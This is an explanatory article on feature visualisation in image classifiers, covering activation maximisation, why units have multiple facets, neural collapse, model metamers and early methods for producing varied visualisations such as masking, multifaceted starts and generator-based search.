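# Diversity terms in feature visualisation

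## What feature visualisation does, and why it usually returns one image

Feature visualisation is a family of methods for finding out what a part of a neural network responds to. A researcher picks the part, makes or finds inputs (usually images) that produce a very strong response, and infers from them what the part detects. In the common version, an algorithm starts with random noise and changes the pixels a little at a time to strengthen the response. Without a diversity term, the method tends to return one image, or a blend of several, even where many dissimilar images would produce a strong response. With a diversity term, the algorithm optimises several images together and lowers their score when they resemble one another.

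### Units, channels and logits

Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes an image as a grid of numbers and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. ImageNet, the usual training set, has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. Each layer between the input and the output computes its numbers from those of the previous layer. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes convolutional networks in which a layer slides a set of small learned filters across the previous layer, sets negative results to zero, and sometimes keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood (pooling).

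A channel is the grid of responses from one filter, which acts as the same detector at every position in the image. A neuron is a single entry in that grid, and "unit" can mean either a channel or a neuron. The last layer has one neuron per class, and each outputs a class logit, a raw score that can take any value. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials.

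Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) made most of the images in *Feature Visualization*, whose recipe later papers still adopt, by maximising a whole channel. For classes, they preferred to maximise logits rather than probabilities. The usual reason, from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, is that an optimiser can raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of the other classes, without making the image more typical of that class. Another explanation is that softmax is hard to optimise through. The algebra gives this some support, because the gradient of a probability has that same probability as a factor, so the pixels receive almost no gradient while the class is improbable. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) lean towards this view in their survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, and report good results from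 maximising the logarithm of the probability, whose gradient lacks that factor.

### Climbing the gradient

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave the technique its name, activation maximisation. In its general form it looks for

x* = argmax over x of [a(x) − R(x)]

Here x is the image, a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit, and R(x) is the regulariser, a penalty that grows as the image departs from some standard of naturalness. No formula yields x* directly, so the algorithm climbs towards it in steps:

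x(t+1) = x(t) + ε₁ · ∂a/∂x(t) − ε₂ · ∂R/∂x(t)

The first image, x(0), is random noise. The network processes it and produces an activation for the unit. Backpropagation, the procedure ordinarily used to train a network's weights, then calculates a derivative for each pixel, which is the rate at which the activation would rise if that pixel became brighter. The algorithm multiplies these derivatives by a small step size, ε₁, and adds them to the image. It also subtracts the penalty's derivatives, scaled by ε₂. If a pixel's activation derivative is 2 and ε₁ is 0.05, the pixel rises by 0.1 before the penalty term is subtracted. The weights stay fixed throughout. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 such steps per image.

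Even for the simplest unit, the optimisation needs some limit on the image. A first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of pixels, so more contrast always means more activation, and without a limit the optimisation never converges. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image to a fixed overall magnitude after every step. Under that constraint, the best input for a first-layer unit is a scaled copy of its filter. Simonyan and colleagues instead used a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared pixel values.

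### Noise, and three remedies

In a deep network, limiting the magnitude is not enough. The supplement to *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) reports that direct gradient ascent on a class probability quickly produces images that the network classifies with over 99.99% confidence but that no person can recognise. Such images are full of high-frequency pattern, meaning brightness or colour that changes sharply from one pixel to the next. Part of the cause is that pooling, and convolutions that skip positions, pass the gradient back unevenly, so some pixels receive more than their neighbours in a checkerboard arrangement. Olah and colleagues consider this an important part of the explanation but say they do not fully understand the rest. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, compare these images to adversarial examples, which are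 images altered imperceptibly to change the network's output. Networks are sensitive to faint high-frequency detail, while natural images consist mostly of low frequencies, so following the raw gradient leads away from natural images.

Researchers have three families of remedy:

- Frequency penalties lower the score of an image whose neighbouring pixels differ sharply, or blur the image slightly at each step.
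- Transformation robustness shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step, so that only patterns which survive small movements build up.
- Learned priors confine the search to images that a separate model, trained on real photographs, can generate or rates as likely.

Blurring removes real edges along with the noise. Learned priors give the most realistic images, but those images are the hardest to trust, because a face in the result may come from the prior rather than the network under study. For this reason, Bladon and Bent (2026) avoided a learned prior in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, which optimised images against a model that predicts human brain activity. Simpler methods are still used on new targets, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a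 large learned set). *SALVE* (2025) visualises these features using penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels, together with random jitter, scaling and rotation.

### Facets, invariances and a measure of likeness

A classifier that has learned to recognise dogs should give a high "dog" logit to both a close-up of a dog's face and a whole dog in profile, though the two pictures look quite different. Such differences in appearance within a class are called intra-class variation. A facet is one of several distinct types of input that activate the same unit. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) gives the example of a "grocery store" neuron, which has to respond to both rows of produce and a storefront.

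A unit is invariant to a gradual change in its input, such as a dog moving slightly to the left or the light dimming, if its response stays nearly the same. The distinction between facets and invariance is not sharp. A unit that responds equally to green, yellow and red peppers has three facets if we consider only those colours, or one invariance to colour if we also count the shades in between.

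Pushing images apart requires a measure of how alike they are. One that recurs in this literature is cosine similarity. Write each image as a list of numbers, treat the list as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and take the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity compares the proportions in two lists of numbers and ignores their overall size. A shopping basket with two apples and one loaf has a similarity of 1 to a basket with four apples and two loaves, because their lists point in the same direction. A basket with only milk is perpendicular to both, so its similarity to each is 0. For images, the numbers may be pixel values or the activations of some layer, and that choice determines what counts as a difference. The 2017 diversity term takes them from a Gram matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of channels is active together.

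### Nine starts, one pattern

The obvious way to get several images is to repeat the climb from different random noise. Erhan and colleagues tried this in 2009 on two kinds of small network, each with three hidden layers, trained on either 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits or 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. They used nine random starts per unit. Most runs ended at roughly the same pattern, and the peak activations were also close to one another. This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer unit is a highly non-convex function of its input, and one would expect it to have many separate peaks. They wrote that either they were consistently lucky or these units had something close to a single peak. They concluded that the peak is easy to find and that displaying it characterises the unit well.

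Later researchers criticised that conclusion more than the experiment. Zeiler and Fergus objected that the optimum gives no information about a unit's invariances, and Nguyen and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that the techniques of the time assumed each neuron detects only one type of feature. One-line summaries of the 2009 report also leave out that the runs no longer converged on a single optimum with patches of 20 × 20 pixels. The report suggests that the method may have worked because digits and tiny patches are simple.

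Published statements about larger networks seem to conflict. Nguyen and colleagues' 2019 survey reports that random starts often converge to similar results. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports that the final image depends on the random starting noise, and a textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), describes the results as heavily dependent on the initial image. Much of the apparent conflict probably comes from different ideas of what counts as the same image. Bladon and Bent ran five starts for each of seven brain regions. Every region produced its own kind of picture, such as streaks for an area tuned to motion, or eyes, noses and jaws for an area tuned to faces, and the five runs for each region differed only in geometry. This evidence is slightly weaker than the grid of pictures suggests, because they replaced one of the five face results with the clearest face their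 pipeline had produced. Each of their targets is also an average over 38 to 523 points on the cortex rather than a single unit.

### Why the climb ends where it does

Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, explain the convergence using the complex cell, a neuron in the visual cortex. It responds to stripes of a certain orientation and width, wherever the light and dark bands fall (the phase of the pattern). If the cell responded equally to every phase, runs from different starting points could end at different phases. In a more realistic model, the cell pools many simpler cells with slightly unequal weights. Its activation stays above 80% of the maximum at every phase, but one phase activates it slightly more than the others, and gradient ascent follows even a slight slope. In their simulation, four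 of six runs ended at the best image.

A simple cell, which responds to only one phase, would have yielded the same sort of picture. The two units therefore look identical although they compute different things, and the picture doesn't show the invariance to phase that distinguishes the complex cell. Restarts also understate invariance in real classifiers, as Cadena and colleagues found in VGG-19, a standard convolutional network.

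Optimising an image for a class logit can also blend different views of the class. Simonyan and colleagues noted that their images captured different aspects of a class's appearance in a single picture. The objective doesn't specify how many dogs to show or from which side, so a muzzle in one corner raises the score, and so does a flank in another. For bell peppers, Nguyen and colleagues proposed that when no facet is specified, different areas of the image may develop into fragments of different facets, mixing colours and scales that no photograph would combine. Their method starts each run from an average of similar photographs, and it produced green peppers and red peppers in separate images.

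### Optimised images against photographs

An optimised image shows that the unit responds to it, but not which parts of the image the unit needs or what else would activate it. Suppose the image shows a dog's face with two large eyes. This combination is enough to activate the unit, but that doesn't establish that the unit is a dog-face detector. The eyes may have been unnecessary, and a whole dog in profile might have activated the unit nearly as well. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of work on both artificial and biological neurons: the most exciting images are a few instances from the vast set that would activate a neuron. These images are also extreme. The best greyscale image that Bladon and Bent found for the face area drove its predicted activity to 0.339, about four times the 0.080 produced by a photograph of a face.

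The alternative is to pass a dataset through the network and keep the images with the highest activations. This gives varied images without extra work, and a researcher can also look at images with moderate activations. But things that occur together in the world also occur together in photographs. If a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, the picture alone does not show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. Zeiler and Fergus, for example, found that the nine image patches that most activated one channel in their network's fifth layer appeared to have little in common. They found the shared cause, grass in the background, only when they projected the activations back onto the pixels.

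Optimisation is better than dataset examples at separating what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause, which Olah and colleagues consider the method's main advantage. An object that contributes nothing to the activation is unlikely to appear in an optimised image unless a prior introduces it. A dataset is also finite, so it may lack an image that would reveal something about the unit, and the customary nine top images may all belong to one facet, according to the 2019 survey. The two approaches often agree. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), optimised images for six concepts, including cars, cats and horses, were consistent with the typical examples from the dataset. Olah and colleagues use both, forming a guess about a unit from optimised images and then checking it against photographs that activate the unit.

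## Why a trained network responds to dissimilar instances of one class

A classifier learns from labels, and one label can cover photographs that look nothing alike. During training, an algorithm passes a photograph through the network, compares the output probabilities with the label, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, which for a single image is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives an error of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives an error of 2.30. The image affects the error only through that probability. Nguyen and colleagues found that ImageNet's "movie theater" class includes both rows of seats in front of a stage and façades at night. The network can have a low error on both only if the same class logit is high for both.

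### A unit with two facets

Several ordinary operations let one unit respond to any of several different patterns. Pooling discards the position of the value it keeps. Setting negative values to zero erases the difference between an input that narrowly fails to match a filter and one that fails completely. A weighted sum can reach the same total in many ways, so a "grocery store" logit may be high because detectors for produce are active or because detectors for a storefront are.

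In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) explain that subsampling and thresholding can make a layer produce the same output for different inputs. The effect accumulates with depth, because two images that produce identical activations at one layer also do so at every later layer. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that invariance therefore cannot decrease from one stage to the next. This fits the finding by Nguyen and colleagues that units in higher layers have more facets than units in lower ones.

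A toy unit with two facets shows what this means for optimisation. Let u and v be perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for each facet, and restrict the input x to length 1 as well. The dot product u·x is then the response of a detector for one facet, and v·x is the response of a detector for the other. The function relu(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unit adds its two detectors:

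a(x) = relu(u·x) + relu(v·x)

The input x = u scores 1 + 0 = 1, and so does x = v. The equal blend, x = (u + v)/√2, also has length 1, but it scores 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41. Anywhere between u and v, both detectors are active and the gradient is u + v, which points towards the blend. Optimisation therefore produces a blend, even if every training photograph shows one facet or the other. The blend's advantage grows with the number of facets, and with ten perpendicular facets it scores 3.16.

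Now suppose the unit takes the larger of the two responses instead:

a(x) = max(u·x, v·x)

Each pure facet still scores 1, but the blend scores only 0.71. The gradient is u when u·x is larger and v when v·x is larger, so gradient ascent ends at whichever facet was closer to the starting point. Repeating it from other points between u and v would eventually find both facets of this unit, but for the summing unit it would return the blend every time.

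Two more variants show how much depends on the details:

| Unit | Score of a pure facet | Score of the equal blend | Where a climb from between u and v ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| relu(u·x) + relu(v·x) | 1 | 1.41 | The blend |
| max(u·x, v·x) | 1 | 0.71 | The nearer facet |
| (u·x)² + (v·x)² | 1 | 1 | Where it began |
| relu(u·x − 0.5) + relu(v·x − 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.41 | A facet or the blend |

The squared version has the same score along the whole arc from u to v, so it behaves like a complex cell that responds equally to every phase. In the last version, each detector contributes only above a threshold of 0.5. A pure facet now scores higher than the blend, but the blend is still a local peak, and a climb that starts within 15 degrees of it ends there.

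A class logit is a weighted sum of thresholded activations, so it most resembles the first row. That fits the blended class images that Simonyan and colleagues obtained. *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2015) describes those images as composites of object parts in different styles.

### Why mixtures keep their class

Wei and colleagues also give a geometric reason why a class can include very different images. Call the activations of the last hidden layer the feature vector f. The logit of class c is w_c·f + b_c, where w_c is a list of weights and b_c is a constant called the bias. Class c leads another class k by

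m(f) = (w_c − w_k)·f + (b_c − b_k)

Suppose a storefront produces the feature vector f₁, a produce aisle produces f₂, and "grocery store" has the highest logit for both. Then its leads over a given rival class, m(f₁) and m(f₂), are both positive. For any α between 0 and 1, its lead for the mixture (1 − α)f₁ + αf₂ is (1 − α)m(f₁) + αm(f₂), which is also positive. If the leads are 3 and 1, for example, the lead for the equal mixture is 2. The same holds for every rival class, so "grocery store" is the top class for every mixture of the two vectors, however far apart they are.

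Wei and colleagues also multiply the mixture by any positive number λ, which turns the region into a cone that starts at the origin. The argument for averages works with any biases, but this scaling requires them to be zero, or at least equal. For example, if the weights contribute 3 to a class's lead over a rival and the biases contribute −1, the class leads by 2. If the features are then scaled to a quarter of their size, the lead becomes 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, so the rival class scores higher.

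The argument applies to feature vectors, not to pictures. The layers before the last one are nonlinear, so averaging two photographs does not average their features, and there may be no image whose features equal the midpoint. The argument still shows that the last layer does not require storefronts and produce aisles to have similar features, only features that fall on the same side of each boundary.

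### Neural collapse

Long training nevertheless seems to bring them together. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven image datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They fitted 480 networks in all, with different learning rates, and kept the one with the best test error for each combination of network and dataset. Training ran for 300 or 350 epochs (passes through the training images), well past the point where the networks classified practically all of those images correctly. During this late phase, the last-layer features of each class moved towards their average. Papyan and colleagues called the process neural collapse and measured it with

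NC1 = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

Here Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their own class averages, Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages around the overall average, and C is the number of classes. The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which acts like division for matrices, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. NC1 therefore compares the spread within classes with the spread between them. If each feature were a single number, with two classes averaging +1 and −1 and every image 0.1 away from its class average, NC1 would be (0.01/1)/2 = 0.005. The class averages also moved towards equal distances from one another, and the classifier's decisions came to match the rule of picking the class with the nearest average.

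In the extreme case of complete collapse, a storefront and a produce aisle would have identical last-layer features and therefore identical logits. Their features would differ only in earlier layers, so a diversity term that compared images by their last-layer features could not distinguish them.

Later work suggests that ordinary networks seldom get that far:

- *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that the spread within a class fell to about 0.00075 of the length of the class average on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It finds substantial spread in large-scale settings, and points out that the ImageNet networks of Papyan and colleagues also kept some, although they trained on only 600 images per class, about half the full set.
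- *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked NC1 in an image network, ResNet-50, on photographs of birds and celebrities, and in a language network, BERT-Base, on two text datasets. After an early drop, NC1 stayed roughly level, and it did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual number of training steps.
- *The Sign Code* (2026) trained small networks of various widths and depths on photographs of house numbers for 80 epochs. In most of them NC1 stayed above 1, so features varied more within classes than between them.

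*Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results with the original ones. Complete collapse is the best solution for cross-entropy when the classes are of equal size, but standard training does not enforce it. Even when the last layer collapses, the rest of the network may not. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) built a "connectome" for each class at each layer, modelled on maps of functional connections derived from brain scans. Late in training, these connectomes became more variable within a class while the last-layer features converged.

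It is also uncertain whether neural collapse extends to images outside the training set, which include every image that optimisation produces. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms collapse on training images but reports that it failed on test images for a ResNet-18 network. However, according to *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023), Galanti and colleagues had found that collapse carries over to test images and even to new classes.

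### What survives the collapse

Yang and colleagues asked whether features that appear to have collapsed still contain differences between kinds of image. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, merged the classes in pairs (airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks), and trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels. This is close to a controlled experiment on facets, because each merged label covered two known, unrelated kinds of image and the network never received the original labels.

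The features collapsed into five clusters by the usual measures, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes and remained after 1,000 epochs. To measure how much information was left, Yang and colleagues projected the features of each merged class onto two dimensions, split them into two groups with a standard clustering algorithm, and trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten groups. It reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test set, about the same as the network achieves when trained on all ten labels. Because clustering doesn't identify which group is dogs and which is airplanes, they tried every assignment of names to groups and reported the best result.

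The ten-cluster structure appeared early in training, and the five labels influenced the features later. When Yang and colleagues instead split each of the ten classes at random to make 20 labels, the features again moved towards ten clusters first. The facets in this experiment therefore came from the images, and the labels only partly erased them.

A network trained on broad classes separates the subclasses within them more clearly when those subclasses differ more. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 official groups of related things. After training on the group labels alone, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but lay apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed. Random groupings of the same 100 classes produced much cleaner separation. Yang and colleagues saw the effect in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and its strength varied with the learning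 rate.

They also proved that such structure can arise in a simple case that resembles the toy unit. Their data come from four well-separated clusters, two for each of two labels, and the network has one hidden layer whose outputs it adds up. After training by gradient descent, two inputs from the same cluster have far more similar hidden activations than two inputs from different clusters with the same label. The hidden units therefore keep the distinction between clusters that the sum discards. A sum does not always favour blends, because these hidden units respond to small inputs in proportion to the cube of the input. If one such unit matched u and another matched v, an equal blend would score only 0.71 times as much as a pure facet.

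### Inputs that only the network treats as alike

In all of these examples, a person would agree that the images belong together, or would at least recognise what each one shows. But networks also treat many inputs that people find unrelated as equivalent. Wei and colleagues give a mild example, in which the subject is still recognisable. They started from copies of a photograph with the colour channels shuffled and produced six garish versions whose features at the last convolutional layer differed by less than 1%.

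Jacobsen and colleagues found that a classifier's output can stay the same even when the subject of the image changes. They built a classifier that loses no information, so it can be run backwards from its output to recover the exact image. It outputs as many numbers as the image contains. The first 1,000 are the class logits, and the rest, which they call nuisance variables, are not used for classification. Its top prediction was wrong for 29.5% of ImageNet validation images, close to the 28.7% of VGG-19. They then combined the logits from one image with the nuisance variables from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting pictures looked like the second image, but the network gave them exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first.

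Some invariance is unavoidable because an image has far more numbers than the network has logits. But here the invariance extended to the content that people use to tell the classes apart. Jacobsen and colleagues found this failure in invertible networks and obtained approximately the same result with an ordinary ResNet-152, by using gradient descent to change one image until its logits matched those of another.

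They attribute this to cross-entropy, which rewards a network for using enough evidence to predict the label but gives no further reward for using all of it. To test this, they added a single pixel to images of handwritten digits, at a position that indicated the class. Networks trained on these images made no errors on the training set. When the pixel was missing at test time, a ResNet misclassified 73.8% of the digits and an invertible network 57.1%, although the digits were intact. In a second test, a background texture indicated the class during training, and the ResNet misclassified 87.8% of the digits when the textures no longer matched the classes. Adding a loss that penalised class information in the nuisance variables reduced the invertible network's error from 57.1% to 34.7% in the pixel test and from 73.7% to 60.0% in the texture test.

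Feather and colleagues measured the gap between networks and people directly using model metamers, which are inputs that differ physically but produce nearly the same activations at a chosen stage of a network. Each metamer began as white noise, and gradient descent changed it until its activations matched those of a photograph. They kept a metamer only if the match was much closer than between random pairs of training images on three separate measures, and if the network assigned it to the same class as the photograph.

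People then sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Twenty-two people saw metamers from five standard networks, and 21 saw metamers from five networks trained on larger datasets. For all ten networks, recognition fell as the matched stage became later, and it was near chance at the latest stages, where many metamers looked like noise. The same happened with networks trained to rely less on texture and with two speech-recognition networks, whose late-stage metamers sounded like noise to listeners. It also happened with networks trained without labels, so labels cannot be the whole explanation for these stranger invariances.

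Many of the invariances are also specific to one network. Other networks mostly failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50. Across networks and stages, the metamers that other networks recognised tended to be the ones people recognised.

The effect of adversarial training, which trains a network on correctly labelled adversarial examples, is less clear. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that it can make excessive invariance worse. The trained classifiers were more likely to keep their prediction when a small change altered the true class. Feather and colleagues found that it made metamers significantly easier for people to recognise, though still harder than photographs. Jacobsen searched close to existing images for changes that alter the class, while Feather and colleagues started from noise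 and set no limit on distance. Among adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers.

These experiments matched whole layers or all the logits at once. Feature visualisation usually concerns a single unit, and matching one number is a far weaker condition, so the set of images that give a unit the same activation must be larger still. A diversity term spreads images across that set, and the regulariser has to keep the differences between them to ones a person would recognise, because the unit's activation does not. Feather and colleagues left regularisers out of their main experiments because they can hide the mismatch with human perception. When they added a common smoothness penalty for one network, its metamers became easier to recognise but did not come close to photographs. The choice of regulariser therefore partly determines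 which of a unit's invariances a set of varied images can show.

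## First attempts with clustering, masking and sampling, 2015 to 2017

The earliest methods for getting varied images from one unit generated each image without comparing it with the others. One method switched off part of the network, another changed the starting image, and a third replaced gradient ascent with a random walk through the images that a generator network could produce. All three used AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, or a close copy of it. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. The fully connected layers are fc6 and fc7, which have 4,096 units each, and fc8, which outputs the 1,000 class logits.

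### One style at a time

Wei and colleagues wanted separate images of the different kinds of object within a class, which they called styles. Each fc7 unit outputs either zero or a positive number, so any photograph divides the 4,096 units into those that are on and those that are off. A mask records this division as a list of ones and zeros. Let M₅, M₆ and M₇ be the masks at the last convolutional layer, fc6 and fc7, let W₆ and W₇ be the weights into fc6 and fc7, and let w_c be the weights of class c in fc8. The gradient of the class logit that reaches the last convolutional layer is then

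w_c M₇ W₇ M₆ W₆ M₅

A zero in M₇ removes every path through the corresponding fc7 unit. Normally the masks change with the image, and Wei and colleagues blamed this unrestricted use of the weights for the composite images that earlier methods produced. They instead collected the fc7 features of many photographs of a class, grouped them into styles, and took the mask for one style. They then maximised the usual class logit with only that style's fc7 units switched on. The paper gives few details of the grouping but mentions NMF, presumably non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each feature vector as a sum of a few non-negative parts.

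The toy unit relu(u·x) + relu(v·x) shows why a mask can help. With both detectors on, gradient ascent ends at a blend of u and v. If the mask switches off the second detector, the gradient is just u, and the ascent ends at the first facet.

*Feature Visualization* later summarised the method as clustering activations and optimising for the cluster centroids, which is a different objective from masking. A centroid is an average feature vector, so optimising for it would mean reproducing each unit's average activation. If one unit averages 4 in a style and another averages 1, the image should activate them in a ratio of roughly 4 to 1. A mask would keep both units and let the class weights determine how much each one counts.

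Masking does not correct the colours, because the network's features change little when the overall colour of an image changes. Wei and colleagues therefore added a patch prior to their regulariser:

R(x) = α‖x‖² + β‖∇x‖² + γ Σ_p ‖x̃_p − d̃_p‖²

The first term penalises large pixel values and the second penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. In the third, x_p is a small patch of the optimised image and d_p is the most similar patch in a database of photographs. The tildes mark patches rescaled by the average and spread of their whole image. The algorithm alternates between finding the nearest photographic patch for every part of the image and moving the image closer to those patches. For class images, the database came from validation photographs of the same class. The only measurements of the prior's benefit come from another task, reconstructing 100 photographs from their convolutional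 features. There the prior reduced the relative error to 0.32, from 0.51 for an earlier method started from noise and 0.45 for that earlier method started from the patch database.

The paper opens with two optimised images of "orange" and two of "pool table", each beside photographs of the matching style. Wei and colleagues call the styles drastically different but do not describe them. For other classes, they attribute the differences to scale, angle, colour, status (an object's state) or content. They also use the masks to redraw a photographed cat's head in three styles of Angora, which differ in features such as head colour.

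Masks at the convolutional layer showed how the visualised features of a class depended on position. Wei and colleagues allowed only part of that layer's 6 × 6 grid to contribute. "Terrier" produced dog heads everywhere, while "monastery" produced domes in the upper part of the grid, windows in the centre and doors in the lower part.

In another experiment they ignored the photographs and switched off fc6 and fc7 units at random, as dropout does to half of these units at each step of AlexNet's training. Two random masks produced different poses, species, layouts or scales, while changing the random starting image had a smaller effect, which agrees with the finding that restarts alone add little variety. The results also make the styles harder to interpret. Random masks produced variety without any grouping of photographs, so some of the variety in the main experiment may come from disabling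 units, regardless of which ones.

Each picture also comes from an altered network, and the paper does not report the logits that the intact network gives these images. Nguyen and colleagues credited Wei and colleagues with the first method for showing several facets, but objected that it had shown only two per class and had no systematic way to find the rest. The three Angoras are an exception to the count of two, but they do not answer the objection about finding the rest.

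### Starting from an average photograph

Multifaceted feature visualisation, the 2016 method of Nguyen and colleagues, leaves the network intact and changes only the starting image. Their idea was that a climb from a blurred version of one facet should stay near it. For a class logit, the algorithm takes all of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class and proceeds as follows:

1. It passes each photograph through the network and records its fc7 code, a list of 4,096 numbers.
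2. Principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the codes vary most, reduces each code to 50 numbers.
3. t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together on a map, places every photograph on a plane.
4. k-means clustering divides the map into k = 10 groups. It assigns each point to the nearest of ten centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.
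5. For each group, the algorithm averages the pixels of the 15 photographs nearest the centre.
6. Activation maximisation starts from that average.

Averages of 15 photographs gave better results than single photographs or averages of 50, 100 or 200. The regularisers were random jitter and a total variation penalty, which smooths an image while preserving sharp edges.

The ten results for "bell pepper" included a single red pepper on a white background, several red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on a plant, on a cutting board and against a dark background. Those for "grocery store" included rows of produce in various colours, a scene with a cashier and a storefront seen from the car park. Those for "pool table" included a close-up of balls on green felt, a table on a white background and tables in dark rooms.

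The network classified two of the images optimised for "grocery store" as "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" as its second prediction. Many training photographs of grocery stores are close-ups of fruit, so these images do show a real facet of the class. But Nguyen and colleagues expected that optimisation without regularisation would have made "grocery store" the top prediction, so the starting image and the regulariser had influenced the images in ways that lowered the "grocery store" logit.

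Hidden units have no labelled photographs, so the algorithm uses the 1,000 images or patches that activate each unit most, taken from 50,000 validation images. Units in the first two layers had no noticeably different facets, although the paper's introduction describes neurons at all levels as multifaceted. From the third layer upwards, the facets differed slightly in rotation, pose and colour. In later layers they differed in the number of objects, and eventually in the kind of scene, such as a close-up of an ostrich's face and a distant pair of ostriches. These examples only illustrate the trend, because Nguyen and colleagues selected them by hand to show variety.

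To test what happens between facets, they also took one photograph from each of two clusters, made eight intermediate images by mixing the pixels in different proportions, and ran the optimisation from each. Each run usually produced one facet or the other. For example, a mixture of large ostrich heads against the sky and ostriches on a plain became one of those scenes, with a different number of birds from the original. This is closer to the toy unit that takes the larger of two responses than to the one that sums them, which would have produced a blend. The comparison is loose, because mixing the pixels of two images does not mix their features, and the regulariser also affects where each run ends.

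### When the starting image made no difference

The same test gave a different result for peppers. Optimisation that started from photographs of stuffed or cut-open peppers ended at whole peppers with inconsistent colours. One of the ten "bell pepper" clusters contained stuffed peppers, but its optimised image did not show them properly either. Nguyen and colleagues suggested three explanations. Stuffed and whole peppers may share so much skin and colour that the starting image is too weak a hint. The network may never have associated the stuffing with the class. Finally, whole peppers may be so common in the training data that optimisation reaches them from a much wider range of starting images. Only the second explanation would mean that stuffed peppers are not a facet of the unit, and the experiment cannot distinguish it from the others.

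Many units in fc6 and fc7 produced one dominant image regardless of the starting image. For example, starting images of a white photocopier and a truck both became a yellow dog. To prevent this, Nguyen and colleagues tried penalising each image for moving away from its starting average in fc7 features, but this brought no improvement in preliminary experiments. They also tried two methods for tracing a unit's activation back to particular pixels, but neither showed whether these units detect several things or one abstract thing.

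This loss of the starting image is reassuring in one respect, because it shows that the logit can override the start. One of the clusters built from the validation images that most activated the "ostrich" logit consisted mostly of wild dogs, cows and giraffes, and the climb from its average still ended at ostriches. But a method that relies on its starting images for variety has no other way to separate the facets once the climb has moved away from those images.

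The algorithm also cannot determine how many facets a class has. Someone has to choose k, the number of clusters, and with k = 10 the algorithm returns ten images whether the class has three facets or thirty. As a result, it may group two facets in one cluster or split a single facet across two. Nguyen and colleagues left finding the true number as an open question.

### Searching with an image generator

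Both methods so far change pixels directly. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) introduced deep generator network activation maximisation (DGN-AM), which instead searches through the inputs of a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers (a code) into an image. The generator had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from their fc6 features. Its training penalised differences from the original in pixels and in features, as well as images that a second network could distinguish from photographs.

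To visualise a unit, the algorithm looks for the code

h* = argmax over h of [a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖]

where G(h) is the image that the generator draws from code h, a is the unit's activation, and λ = 0.005. The gradient passes from the unit back through the image and the generator to the code, while both networks stay fixed. After computing how strongly each of the 4,096 entries varies across real photographs, the algorithm also limits each entry to between zero and three standard deviations. A small change in the code can alter a whole object at once, so the images have far more coherent shapes than those made pixel by pixel.

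DGN-AM's images have little variety. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it produced close-ups of one plant on a green background, with two or three flowers seen from slightly different angles. These images closely resembled the nine photographs that activate the cardoon logit most, while a random selection of cardoon photographs was much more varied.

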